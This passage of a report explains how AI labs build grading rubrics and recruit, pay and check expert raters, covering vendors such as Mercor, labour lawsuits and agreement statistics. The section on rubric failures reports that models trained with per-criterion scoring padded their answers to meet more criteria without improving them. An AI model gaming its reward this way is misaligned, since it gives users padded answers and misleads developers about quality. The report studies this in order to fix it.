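The rubric mattered more for the final result. The search system placed a passage with the answer among its top three results for 68.0% of questions after training with the pass-or-fail reward, 71.9% with the finer search score, and 74.0% with the rubric added. The headline gain of six points is the difference between the first and last figures. But the researchers also replaced groups without variation in the dense-reward runs, and not in the pass-or-fail run. Comparing the last two figures is fairer, and puts the rubric's contribution at about two points.

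Searching with the original, unrewritten question also gave 71.9%, so the full method improved on it by only about two points. The gain was nearly the same at three rubric weights, and two graders not used in training also rated the resulting answers slightly higher. Since the questions were general knowledge, the experiment does not show how well 100 judgements would capture expertise in finance.

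### How rubrics fail and what can repair them

A rubric's author cannot foresee every mistake. Suppose an answer tells the man with the tight chest to call an ambulance, mentions a heart attack and warns him not to drive, but also recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine he has at home. The answer would still get a perfect score on the rubric above, which has no criterion about medicines. Models do not seem good at anticipating such mistakes either. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written pitfalls from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that predicting a model's most serious errors often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

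Developers can repair a rubric by looking for missing criteria during training. The OnlineRubrics method compares the model's current answers with those of a reference model and turns the differences into new criteria. NAVER rewrote its rubrics during the last stage of training, using the model's latest attempts and reference answers from four other models. This added 3.1 points on HealthBench Hard and 1.5 on HealthBench Professional, without adjustment for length. In Feedback-to-Rubrics, another method in the survey by Chen and colleagues, researchers use a rubric to predict experts' comments on a text and treat wrong predictions as signs of a gap in the rubric.

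A model can also gain points by mentioning everything on the list, even if that doesn't improve the answer. NAVER found this when it trained one copy of its model with separate scoring and another with overall scoring. Under separate scoring, answers grew to about twice the length and met 89.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9% under overall scoring. Separate scoring also led to a higher raw score on HealthBench Professional, 68.3 against 64.1. But its length-adjusted scores were lower, at 44.6 against 53.5 on HealthBench Professional and 3.8 against 31.9 on HealthBench Hard.

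A likely explanation, given in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, is that scoring criteria separately rewards an answer for each extra one it meets, while a grader giving one overall rating may stop raising it when more material no longer improves the answer. NAVER chose overall scoring for this reason. HealthBench Professional also adjusts its official score for length, so that answers don't score higher just for being longer.

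When a task involves taking action, a grader can check the result instead of the model's description of it. PhysicianBench gives models 100 tasks in a simulated system of patient records. Programs check whether a model has changed the records correctly, and a rubric covers its reasoning and written notes. Among the ten best models in *InclusionMed*, the median failure rate was 12.8% on checks of clinical reasoning and 17.4% on checks of actions. Grading only the reasoning would miss some of the failed actions.

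Criteria can also conflict. A more complete answer may be harder to read, and adding up points hides the trade-off. In the version of KMed-31B that answers without a separate reasoning step, training raised the completeness score on HealthBench Hard from 21.4 to 45.8 but lowered communication quality from 73.0 to 69.8. Adding up points also lets smaller merits make up for a serious omission. On the example rubric, an answer that mentions a heart attack and tells the man not to drive, but doesn't tell him to call an ambulance, scores 0.5, while the answer that tells him to call one but adds that he can wait if the pain eases scores only 0.3.

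Overall scoring lets the grader weigh such conflicts case by case, but makes it harder to see why an answer lost points. Another fix is a gate, a criterion that multiplies the rest of the score instead of adding to it. Bansal and colleagues used one in their search score, where a rewritten question that kept none of the original's important words could receive at most 40% of the points for finding the answer. They did not test the gate separately, so we don't know how much it helped. For the man with the tight chest, a physician could set the whole score to zero unless the answer tells him to call an ambulance.

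Specialists may recognise a good answer without being able to say what makes it good. Researchers try to get at this knowledge through examples. Bansal and colleagues asked experts to explain their grades for particular rewritten questions instead of writing general rules. Other methods in the survey by Chen and colleagues derive criteria from the differences between preferred and rejected answers, or draw out people's unstated preferences through dialogue. CLR-voyance, a medical project, derives criteria from what happened to real patients, so it does not depend on what physicians can put into words. Reference answers may also help, since an expert can include an important detail without stating the rule behind it.

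Better wording of the criteria alone is unlikely to eliminate disagreement among physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion physicians were applying explained at most 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Most of the variation came from the particular case, and neither medical specialty nor answer length predicted much of it.

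## How labs recruit and organise expert raters

Labs get much of their expert feedback through data vendors, companies that recruit raters and sell their work to AI developers. Lab staff decide what work to order, either write or approve the instructions, and check the completed work. Some labs also employ raters directly.

### From a weakness to a dataset

Labs usually order expert data after finding something a model does badly. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, gives the example of a lab that finds its model weak in chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. The chemists work until they have produced enough material for a batch. The vendor then pauses the job while the lab tests how the batch affects the model.

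Suppose a model tells people with signs of a heart attack to wait for an appointment. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Program Manager, Human Data Campaigns*, the manager would agree with researchers on what data to collect, how to measure its quality and what would count as success. They might order 500 conversations from emergency physicians, with a rubric for each. Success might mean the retrained model sends more people with warning signs to hospital without also sending everyone with heartburn.

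Another manager runs the project from day to day. The duties in OpenAI's *Program Manager, Human Data* include writing the instructions, calibrating raters to apply them consistently, checking finished work and giving raters feedback. This manager also deals with the vendors. OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Human Data* describes a searchable list of experts available for new projects, which is meant to reduce the recruiting needed for each one.

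Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. According to its job advertisements, a Data Operations Manager is responsible for the whole pipeline "from requirements to production", including vendors and quality standards. A Human Data Operations Associate turns researchers' needs into specifications, writes labelling instructions and reviews the data. Anthropic's Human Data Interfaces team builds the software that vendors use to collect data.

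Anthropic has advertised for a *Program Operations Manager, Human Data* to onboard its outside experts, who include clinical pharmacists, securities lawyers, physicists and philosophers. The manager gives them accounts and access, answers their questions, and reconciles Anthropic's records with the vendor's. Each week the manager also reports how many experts there are, how long new ones take to become productive, and which fields they cover. According to the advertisement, Anthropic is still building these processes and expects the volume of work to expose gaps in them.

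Vendors can automate almost all of their recruitment. Dzieza describes a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who applied to the vendor Mercor. An AI interviewer questioned her on camera about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job if she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading checklists. Each task took several hours, and other raters then reviewed the results.

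Some orders need more preparation. Labs may want only tasks that their current model fails, so raters must find its weak spots before they can write a rubric. In what Mercor calls world-building, a group of lawyers, bankers or consultants acts as a team at an invented company and writes a hundred or more of its documents. Another group of raters then uses the documents to set problems for a model. In one project, the company was a mining business considering a move into data centres.

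The first batch is in effect a pilot. If the data helps, the lab may order more, but often of a slightly different kind. New instructions can make each task take longer than the vendor assumed when it set its price, and the vendor then cuts pay or presses raters to work faster. The lab may also decide that it has enough data, or give the next order to another vendor.

In principle, a lab can test whether a batch of data helped simply by training one copy of a model with it and another without it, then comparing them on prompts neither copy has seen. In a public example, Skywork AI experimented with batches of preference comparisons and found that more careful checking produced a better reward model. A good result on one batch doesn't guarantee a good result on the next, especially if the instructions or the raters have changed.

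### In-house teams, managed vendors and marketplaces

These arrangements differ most in who bears the cost when there is no work. A lab with its own raters has to pay them between projects or dismiss them. A managed vendor, which employs and supervises raters on a lab's behalf, takes on some of that cost. On a marketplace, which matches independent contractors with short projects, the raters bear nearly all of it.

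xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has an in-house team of what it calls AI tutors. xAI's *AI Healthcare and Administration Tutor* asks for professional experience in a job such as managing a clinic or working as a medical secretary. After a 15-minute phone call, candidates discuss their expertise in depth, complete a take-home exercise and meet the team, all within about a week. New tutors train for two weeks during Californian office hours. They then label data, choose difficult problems from their own field and help the technical staff improve the labelling tools. That last duty is a real advantage of an in-house team, because a tutor who finds that a form has no place for an important detail can tell someone who is able to change it.

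xAI's demand for raters still fluctuated even though it had its own team. According to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, which cites Business Insider, the company emailed at least 500 of its team of about 1,500 on 12 September 2025 to say that it was cutting back on generalist tutors. The tutors lost access to xAI's systems after the notice, but the company was to pay them until their contracts ended on 30 November. xAI also announced that it would "immediately surge" its team of specialist tutors tenfold and was hiring across science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

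By June 2026 the team included "hundreds of experts" in subjects from finance to science, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). xAI had promised to multiply the team's size without giving a starting number, so this count doesn't show whether it met its target. That month Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet service Starlink, took over the team from Diego Pasini, a college-aged engineer who had been at xAI for a year and a half.

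Days earlier, the Chinese news site DoNews (2026) had reported that xAI had temporarily stopped hiring tutors, including accountants, scientists and comedians, because its human resources department could not keep up with the candidates. The report was machine-generated, so it is weak evidence on its own. If there was a freeze, it was short or incomplete. On 8 June, Liang (2026) reported in *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* that xAI was advertising for Chinese-language tutors.

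Google relies heavily on managed vendors. Contractors such as Hitachi-owned GlobalLogic supply thousands of people who rate and rewrite answers for its Gemini models. GlobalLogic calls its more qualified raters "super raters", some of whom have master's degrees or doctorates. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 people working on Google's AI products, in at least two rounds and without warning. Because these raters worked for a contractor, Google could reduce the work without dismissing any of its own employees.

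Mercor is the best-known marketplace. Three 19-year-olds, Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, founded it in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies through AI interviews. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, so it switched to supplying them. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mercor, about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. As well as matching workers with clients, it assigns supervisors, sets target times and removes people from projects.

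Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that the client had cancelled it. She had been counting on the money for the first and last month's rent on a flat. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. On that project, managers announced new tasks at short notice, and raters rushed to finish as many as they could before none were left.

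The largest cancellation that Dzieza describes involved crowd raters, about 5,000 people who were tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour. Mercor had told them the work would last until the end of 2025, but ended the project in early November, citing "scope changes". It then invited them to a new project called Nova, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour. When Business Insider (2025) reported on the end of the Meta project, a Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong. Meta declined to comment.

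Mercor responds that it offers contract work by the project, which can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. Mercor also says it gives workers as much notice as it can, according to Longreads (2026). Mercor's response fits how labs order data, but it doesn't explain why raters heard that the Meta project would run for almost two months longer than it did.

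Other vendors work similarly. On Surge AI's platform, raters often learn that they have lost their work only when they log in and find no tasks. A senior employee of another large data company told Dzieza that labs give vendors little warning, either because they don't yet know what data they need or because they are comparing prices. A vendor may therefore train a thousand people for an order that never arrives.

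### Covering many fields at once

How hard it is to find experts depends on how narrowly the lab defines the field. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with university degrees, and one applicant, Katya, applied for dozens of Mercor projects to get three. There were plenty of applicants, partly because hiring elsewhere was weak. But a lab that has been buying chemistry data may suddenly want only organic chemists, and the vendor then removes everyone else from the project. If a lab wants 20 people with the same rare speciality, a large pool of graduates is not much help.

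High pay for some specialists suggests that they are in short supply. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*, from October 2026, also mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. But advertised maximums are an imperfect measure of scarcity, because vendors can use them to attract applicants and then pay them less.

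Demand for raters also shifts between fields, and it can end in a field as the model improves. One rater with a master's degree in linguistics worked steadily for a year writing rubrics for questions that the model could not answer. Late in 2025, the model began to find the right papers even on obscure theories and Indigenous languages. The rater's output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best, and colleagues on the project had the same trouble. When the project closed, the rater found openings only for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers, and had been out of work for five months when Dzieza's article appeared.

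Raters cope by working for several vendors. Longreads reports that the screenwriter Ruth Fowler joined and lost seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Because of this turnover, raters who have just learned a lab's instructions may be gone when the lab places its next order. A roster like OpenAI's can help the lab find them again if they are still available.

Reviewers are harder to find than raters because they need the same knowledge and must also be willing to spend time on other people's work. A reviewer without medical training can check the format of a rubric about chest pain, but not whether the dose it recommends is dangerous. Assigning at least three experts to every rubric, as OpenAI did for HealthBench Professional, would multiply the demand for specialists who are already scarce.

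Many raters say their managers did not know their field. Lawyers, designers, writers and scientists at Mercor complained to Dzieza about managers in their twenties who barely understood the professions they were trying to automate. In *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), Fowler describes grading a chatbot's replies to people in emotional distress from 1 to 5 and justifying each grade in writing. The project manager was a 22-year-old graduate who had hoped to become an investment banker. The manager oversaw about ten "team leaders" and "data managers", and raters could bring difficult cases to a daily video call. These accounts are good evidence of poor supervision but weaker evidence about the data, because a project manager may not check the answers, and neither Dzieza nor Fowler compares the quality of projects under different managers.

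Inconsistent instructions are a more direct threat to quality. Raters at Mercor told Dzieza that managers contradicted one another. A reality-television producer recalled asking for guidance and getting a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment". People who guessed wrong could lose their place on the project. If half the physicians on a project think an answer should name a heart attack as a possible cause, and the other half think this would frighten the patient, their rubrics will reward opposite answers to nearly the same question. Collecting more data also won't make up for a rule that changed halfway through the project if nobody recorded when it changed.

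Some of the confusion may start at the vendor. Gazetteer SF reported that Mercor's own staff worked until 2 a.m. on incoherent projects with unrealistic deadlines, while the company kept reorganising teams and priorities. Hagberg replied that Mercor bases employment decisions on performance, business needs and customer needs.

Secrecy makes it harder for raters to resolve such confusion themselves. Vendors give projects code names and refer to the lab only as "the client". Contracts forbid raters who work out which lab it is from telling even their colleagues. One rater, a former online tutor, marked to the millisecond when people in audio clips started and stopped speaking. He guessed he was helping a model hold more natural conversations, but nobody had told him what the work was for. A lawsuit filed in December 2025 alleges that a man learned only after accepting a Mercor project that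 he would be recording himself reading sexually explicit scripts.

Labs have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since a competitor could learn from an order for data what a model is bad at. But the purpose of a task often affects what a good answer is. A physician writing a reply about chest pain needs to know whether the reader will be a frightened patient or an emergency doctor. In an advertisement for a technical program manager, OpenAI proposes office hours with researchers and information sessions for everyone who trains its models, where raters could ask about a task's purpose. Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the industry, told Dzieza that secrecy also has a commercial use, because raters who can't say what they have worked on can't use that experience to ask for more money.

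### When a vendor becomes a risk

A vendor that serves several labs learns which fields they are spending on, which tasks their models fail at and what they consider a good answer. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale's other customers then had to consider that a direct competitor part-owned a company with access to their plans.

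Several of Scale's clients left. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end the relationship, and OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale. According to Business Insider, Mercor and other vendors picked up business from departing clients. Mercor's head of product told the outlet that month that Mercor was working with six of the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies.

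That concentrated a lot of sensitive work in another vendor. In spring 2026 Mercor confirmed a security breach, which it linked to attackers tampering with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use to connect their software to language models. Wired reported in April that Meta had paused its projects with Mercor. OpenAI had not paused its projects, but was investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data. It said its users' data was unaffected. The two companies may have responded differently because they had shared different material with Mercor.

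The breach also affected raters. Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal (2026) reported in April that workers were suing Mercor for collecting and exposing their personal data. A marketplace that interviews applicants on video, runs background checks and monitors their computers can expose much more than names and bank accounts. Most applicants never get a project, so people can hand over this information without earning anything.

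The breach does not appear to have ended Mercor's growth. In late 2026, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that the company planned to open an office in Asia the following year and hoped to win Chinese model developers as clients. If it succeeds, it will sell expert work to competitors of its American customers, and those customers will have to rely on Mercor's internal controls to keep their orders separate from their competitors' orders.

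A lab can reduce these risks by dividing its orders among vendors, so that none of them sees everything. It can also keep its own list of experts or have raters work in its own software. These measures require more staff, and dividing an order makes it harder to keep the instructions consistent.

### Pay and spending

Hourly rates depend mainly on the field and on how easily the vendor could replace the expert. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors earn hundreds of dollars an hour. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) found a Mercor listing for financial advisers to check how a model builds portfolios and retirement plans. xAI's *Business Expert* (2026) advertises an in-house job for a human resources specialist.

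| Work | Hourly pay | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | October 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Financial adviser, Mercor | $90–150 | July 2026 | InvestmentNews |
| Human-resources specialist, xAI | $45–100 | April 2026 | xAI |
| Tagging Instagram videos, Mercor | $21, later $16 | November 2025 | Dzieza |

The first three rows show advertised rates, and raters may earn less. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said pay fell and targets rose as projects continued. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than her first and required her to find prompts the model would fail on. Some raters worked unpaid hours to meet the targets. Others did well, including a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

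Moneywise, citing Bloomberg, reports that Mercor pays contractors more than $2 million a day. Averaged over the 30,000 people who work on the platform in a week, that is roughly $470 each a week, or about five hours' pay at the lowest rate in the listing for financial advisers. Individual earnings vary widely, but the average suggests that most raters work few hours or are paid far less than the hourly rates that attract attention.

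Dzieza reports that AI companies are paying professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. The lab employees who manage this work earn much steadier incomes than most of the people who do it. OpenAI advertises $207,000 to $328,000 a year for its two program-manager roles, and Anthropic advertises $250,000 to $365,000 for a data operations manager.

### Disputes over who employs the rater

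Vendors classify most marketplace raters as independent contractors. Under that classification, vendors owe them no overtime, paid leave, health insurance or unemployment benefits, and can keep more raters waiting for work than they need at almost no cost. In the six months before Dzieza's article appeared in March 2026, workers filed three class-action suits against Mercor. Other workers had already sued Surge AI and Scale AI, and Scale was settling.

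The plaintiffs argue that the vendors have misclassified them. Contractors normally decide when and how to do a job, but according to the suits, these companies exert "extraordinary control". Raters describe compulsory video meetings, target times and supervisors who threaten to remove anyone who works too slowly. The plaintiffs also say the vendors train people for a kind of work that exists only on their platforms, so raters can't offer the same service elsewhere as an independent accountant or plumber could.

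Mercor emphasises that the work is temporary and that its role descriptions and onboarding materials make this clear. This addresses the complaint about sudden endings better than the one about control, because the length of a job doesn't determine whether it is employment. Even a short job can be employment if the company directs how and when people do it.

Classifying raters as independent contractors affects their pay as well as their benefits. Mercor's $16 rate for Project Nova was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote on Slack that Mercor would not actively recruit in states with a higher minimum, but that people already on the project there could continue at $16. Minimum-wage laws generally don't cover independent contractors, but such an offer would be unlawful for employees.

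Many of Google's raters are employees of outside companies, so the dispute there is over which company is responsible for their conditions. Some raters whom GlobalLogic dismissed in 2025 believed it was punishing them for complaining about pay and job security. Two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes over workers' right to organise. Google replied that the raters work for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which are responsible for their conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. Google's orders largely determine how much work the raters have, but only their formal employer accepts a duty to bargain with them.

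Glenn Danas is a partner at Clarkson, a law firm suing Mercor and several other data companies. He compares the raters to Uber drivers a decade ago, but thinks they are in some ways easier to replace. Drivers have to be in the same city as their passengers, so they can organise and press for local rules, whereas a vendor facing stricter rules in California can recruit raters elsewhere. This is less true of work that depends on a local licence or legal system, such as advice on American securities law, and the experts who do it may have more bargaining power than most.

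## How labs check raters' work and handle disagreement

A lab that orders 500 rubrics from emergency physicians can't pay a second group to redo them all, so it checks samples, compares raters with one another and watches for signs of carelessness. Labs and vendors combine several controls because each misses mistakes that another may catch.

### Checks from hiring to removal

A project usually begins with a qualification test. Applicants do sample tasks or answer interview questions, and the vendor rejects those who lack the knowledge or can't follow instructions. Passing the test is poor evidence of how carefully someone will work after hundreds of tasks, and applicants may have gotten their answers from a friend or a chatbot. Bindley reports in *The Newest Gig Economy* that Mercor requires a small percentage of applicants to share their screens.

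New raters may then calibrate by judging the same examples and comparing their verdicts with one another's or with the lab's. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a study in which people tried to find the right answer with help from arguing language models, 30 crowd raters spent a week on 24 practice questions and saw the correct answer after each one. Calibration exposes different readings of the instructions before they spread through a dataset. It can't replace years of medical training, and raters' judgments may diverge again once the shared sessions stop.

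During the project, the lab can mix in items whose answers it already knows, often called golden questions, to catch raters who click at random or have stopped reading. A small number of these gives only a rough measure of accuracy. Suppose a project drops anyone who gets fewer than 15 of 20 two-way choices right. About 2% of raters who guessed at random would pass, and about 20% of raters who are normally right 80% of the time would fail. Raters who learn to recognise the golden questions can answer only those carefully. And if the lab's own answer is wrong, the raters who know the subject best are marked wrong.

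Labs can check raters' work without knowing the correct answer by collecting duplicate labels. Giving the same item to several people exposes individual mistakes, and giving it to the same person twice exposes judgments that change from one day to the next. Neither method catches a mistake that every rater makes consistently.

An expert who reviews work such as rubrics can catch errors, like a dangerous dose, that counting matching labels would not reveal. But a reviewer who sees the rater's answer first may go along with it, and one who has only a few minutes per item will mostly check the format. When the reviewer and the rater disagree, an adjudicator, usually someone more senior, decides between them. This gives the lab one label to train on, but if the lab keeps only that label, it loses the record that two qualified people disagreed. The adjudicator's mistakes also go into the data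 unchecked.

Finally, the lab can discard an item or all of a rater's work, or drop the rater. After a further week of work, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* cut its group from 30 to 21. The researchers removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with other raters and everyone whose written explanations they had graded "low". They then found that ranking the raters by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement, so agreement was a good substitute for accuracy on these questions, which had right answers. On a question of clinical judgement, the same rule could remove a competent psychiatrist who belongs to a minority school of thought.

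### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look high because one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 answers:

| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A accepts | 60 | 10 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 answers, and each accepts 70. If they had handed out those acceptances at random, both would have accepted 49% of the answers (0.7 × 0.7) and both would have rejected 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would have agreed 58% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

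kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If the reviewers still agreed on 80 answers but each accepted 90, they would never have rejected the same answer. Chance agreement would then be 82%, and kappa would be −0.11.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of how safely models act as counsellors, shows how much agreement and kappa can differ. It compared a model's verdicts on whether each of 100 dialogues was harmful with those of two experts. Agreement ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, but kappa was only 0.327 to 0.387, which is "fair" on a common scale. The model caught at least 91.5% of the dialogues the experts considered harmful. If most of the dialogues were harmful, as the low kappa suggests, a model that flagged nearly everything would have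 scored well on both agreement and detection.

Kappa doesn't show who is right. Two physicians who learned the same outdated dose would get a kappa of 1 on questions about it.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that weights votes by each rater's estimated reliability. It estimates reliability and the true labels together, so it doesn't need any right answers in advance.

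The calculation starts from provisional labels, usually the majority verdicts. It treats these as correct and estimates how often each rater accepts good answers and how often they accept bad ones. It then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters with better records. It uses the new labels to update the reliability estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Because the method estimates the two kinds of error separately, it can allow for strict raters. If someone rejects many good answers but rarely accepts a bad one, their acceptance is strong evidence that an answer is good.

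Suppose the method has found that Ana is right 90% of the time and that Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, whichever label is correct. Ana rejects an answer, and Ben and Carl accept it. If good and bad answers are equally common, the odds that the answer is good are:

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 0.25

That is one to four, or a 20% probability, so the method overrules the majority and sides with Ana.

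This multiplication is valid only if the raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose Ben and Carl paste every question into the same chatbot, which is wrong 20% of the time, while Ana is always right. Ben and Carl always agree, so they win every majority vote. The method starts by rating them 100% reliable and Ana 80%, and later rounds reinforce those ratings. The same thing happens when several raters share mistakes because they follow the same wrong guideline or went to the same medical school. Adding more raters who share a mistake increases the probability that the method assigns to the wrong answer. Golden questions can correct these ratings because their answers come from outside the group, provided the lab got those answers right.

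Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use a related method to estimate how attentively each chatbot user chooses between two answers. One answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, so attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often. But a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive and comparing two models of similar quality, or the stronger model may always be better and the user may be choosing at random four times out of five. It's impossible to tell which from the user's choices alone, so Cai and Li suggest first having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs to establish how often the stronger model gives the better answer.

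### Four reasons for disagreement

When two raters disagree, one may have made an error, the instructions may be vague, the item may lack information, or the raters may hold different professional views. The lab needs to know which cause applies, because a remedy for one can make another worse.

A rater who has made an error would usually change the verdict on a second look. For example, a physician might skim the chest-pain message, miss the aching arm and approve a reply about muscle strain. Labs catch most such errors through duplicate labels and review, and averaging reduces the effect of the rest.

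Vague instructions cause disagreements that remain when raters review the same item again. If a guideline asks for a "helpful" reply, one rater may reward information, another comfort and a third practical steps. Each rater can be consistent, so giving them the same item twice won't reveal the problem. The lab has to ask raters how they interpreted the word and then rewrite the guideline, because removing the outvoted raters would leave it just as vague.

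When a conversation leaves out information, raters fill the gaps themselves. If a man reports a tight chest, one physician may assume he smokes heavily and another that he recently lifted something heavy. Physicians grading answers for HealthBench disagreed more often when the conversation lacked context. Adding the missing facts helps if they are available. Otherwise, the lab can ask raters what the model should find out before it gives advice.

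Expert raters who read carefully, understand the criteria in the same way and know the same facts can still differ in their judgement. More training on the instructions can then make their labels match, but only by having some experts apply a standard they don't hold.

### When clinicians disagree

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped improve how ChatGPT answers people who may be suicidal, psychotic or emotionally dependent on the chatbot. They wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's answers and rated them for safety, and advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 answers from old and new models. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the category.

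In 71% to 77% of cases, the experts agreed on whether an answer was desirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability and acknowledges that even experts sometimes disagree about the best response. It doesn't report kappa, and the percentages are hard to interpret without it. Kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians called half of the answers undesirable, but only about 0.09 to 0.28 if they called a fifth undesirable.

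OpenAI also had an automated grader score the new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and the grader judged that 91% of the model's answers complied with the desired behaviour. The grader applied OpenAI's taxonomies, which are written guides to what the model should and shouldn't do. A model can score highly against such a guide even where clinicians disagree, because whoever wrote the guide has already chosen among the clinicians' views.

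OpenAI doesn't explain what the clinicians disagreed about. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied what experts disagree about by having three psychiatrists each rate 360 replies from four models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists shared a rubric with eight factors. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention-deficit disorder. The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences between the replies explain almost all of the variation in scores and near 0 when they explain almost none. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum.

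A low correlation could also arise because the replies were of similar quality, or because the psychiatrists had only a short text and no patient to observe. But their scores differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which careless errors wouldn't produce. In interviews they described different approaches. One put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and another emphasised the person's culture.

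Suppose someone writes that they sometimes hope not to wake up. A safety-first psychiatrist may give a reply 1 out of 5 because it doesn't start with a crisis line, while another gives it 5 because it asks a gentle question and keeps the person talking. The average is 3, which neither would defend. Jafari and colleagues argue that training on such averages can produce incoherent behaviour, and that adding more raters won't help. With only three psychiatrists, their study can show that this kind of principled disagreement exists, but not how common each approach is.

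Detailed criteria can increase agreement among raters. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among non-expert raters who judged replies to people with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria the researchers developed with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists. This agreement shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, which is useful for training, but other psychiatrists might still reject them.

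### Selecting raters by agreement

Two early projects took opposite positions on whether to select raters based on agreement. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had candidates flag sensitive text and rank model answers, then compared their choices with its researchers'. It aimed for at least 75% agreement on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, where OpenAI looked for an average score of 6 out of 7, and named the groups and topics for which they felt they could recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI treated these criteria as soft limits and made the final selection by judgement. Customers' prompts covered almost anything and could be sensitive, so OpenAI screened for people who would notice sensitive content and respond well.

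Anthropic chose not to filter this way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that the researchers mostly let crowd raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as valuable as a smaller, intensively checked dataset. They looked at the roughly 20 most prolific raters, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those who held varied and sophisticated conversations with the model. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to check than judgment.

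The team later found that its researchers agreed with the crowd raters only about 63% of the time, which it called poor compared with similar projects, including InstructGPT. Some of the disagreement was plain error by the raters, who often preferred answers with broken web links even though they had been instructed that "lying isn't helpful". A golden question with a dead link would have caught this error without imposing anyone's taste on the raters.

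*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to decide between the two policies. If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement to new cases, it makes sense to compare them with the designers. If they are supplying evidence about a fact, their agreement is a reasonable sign that they are right. But if they are meant to represent the range of views in a population, neither test works, because a good sample of a divided population will disagree. A single project may need raters in all three roles. A lab could require agreement on whether a link works or a dose is safe and still accept disagreement on whether a joke is in bad taste.

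### Ratings that may not be preferences

A rater may have no real opinion even when no other rater disagrees. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers have put great effort into combining preferences but very little into checking whether raters' answers reflect real preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no view, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. The paper calls such an answer a non-attitude. People assemble a constructed preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it may change when they think of something else. A measurement artefact comes from a confusing form or a misread task. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across different wordings.

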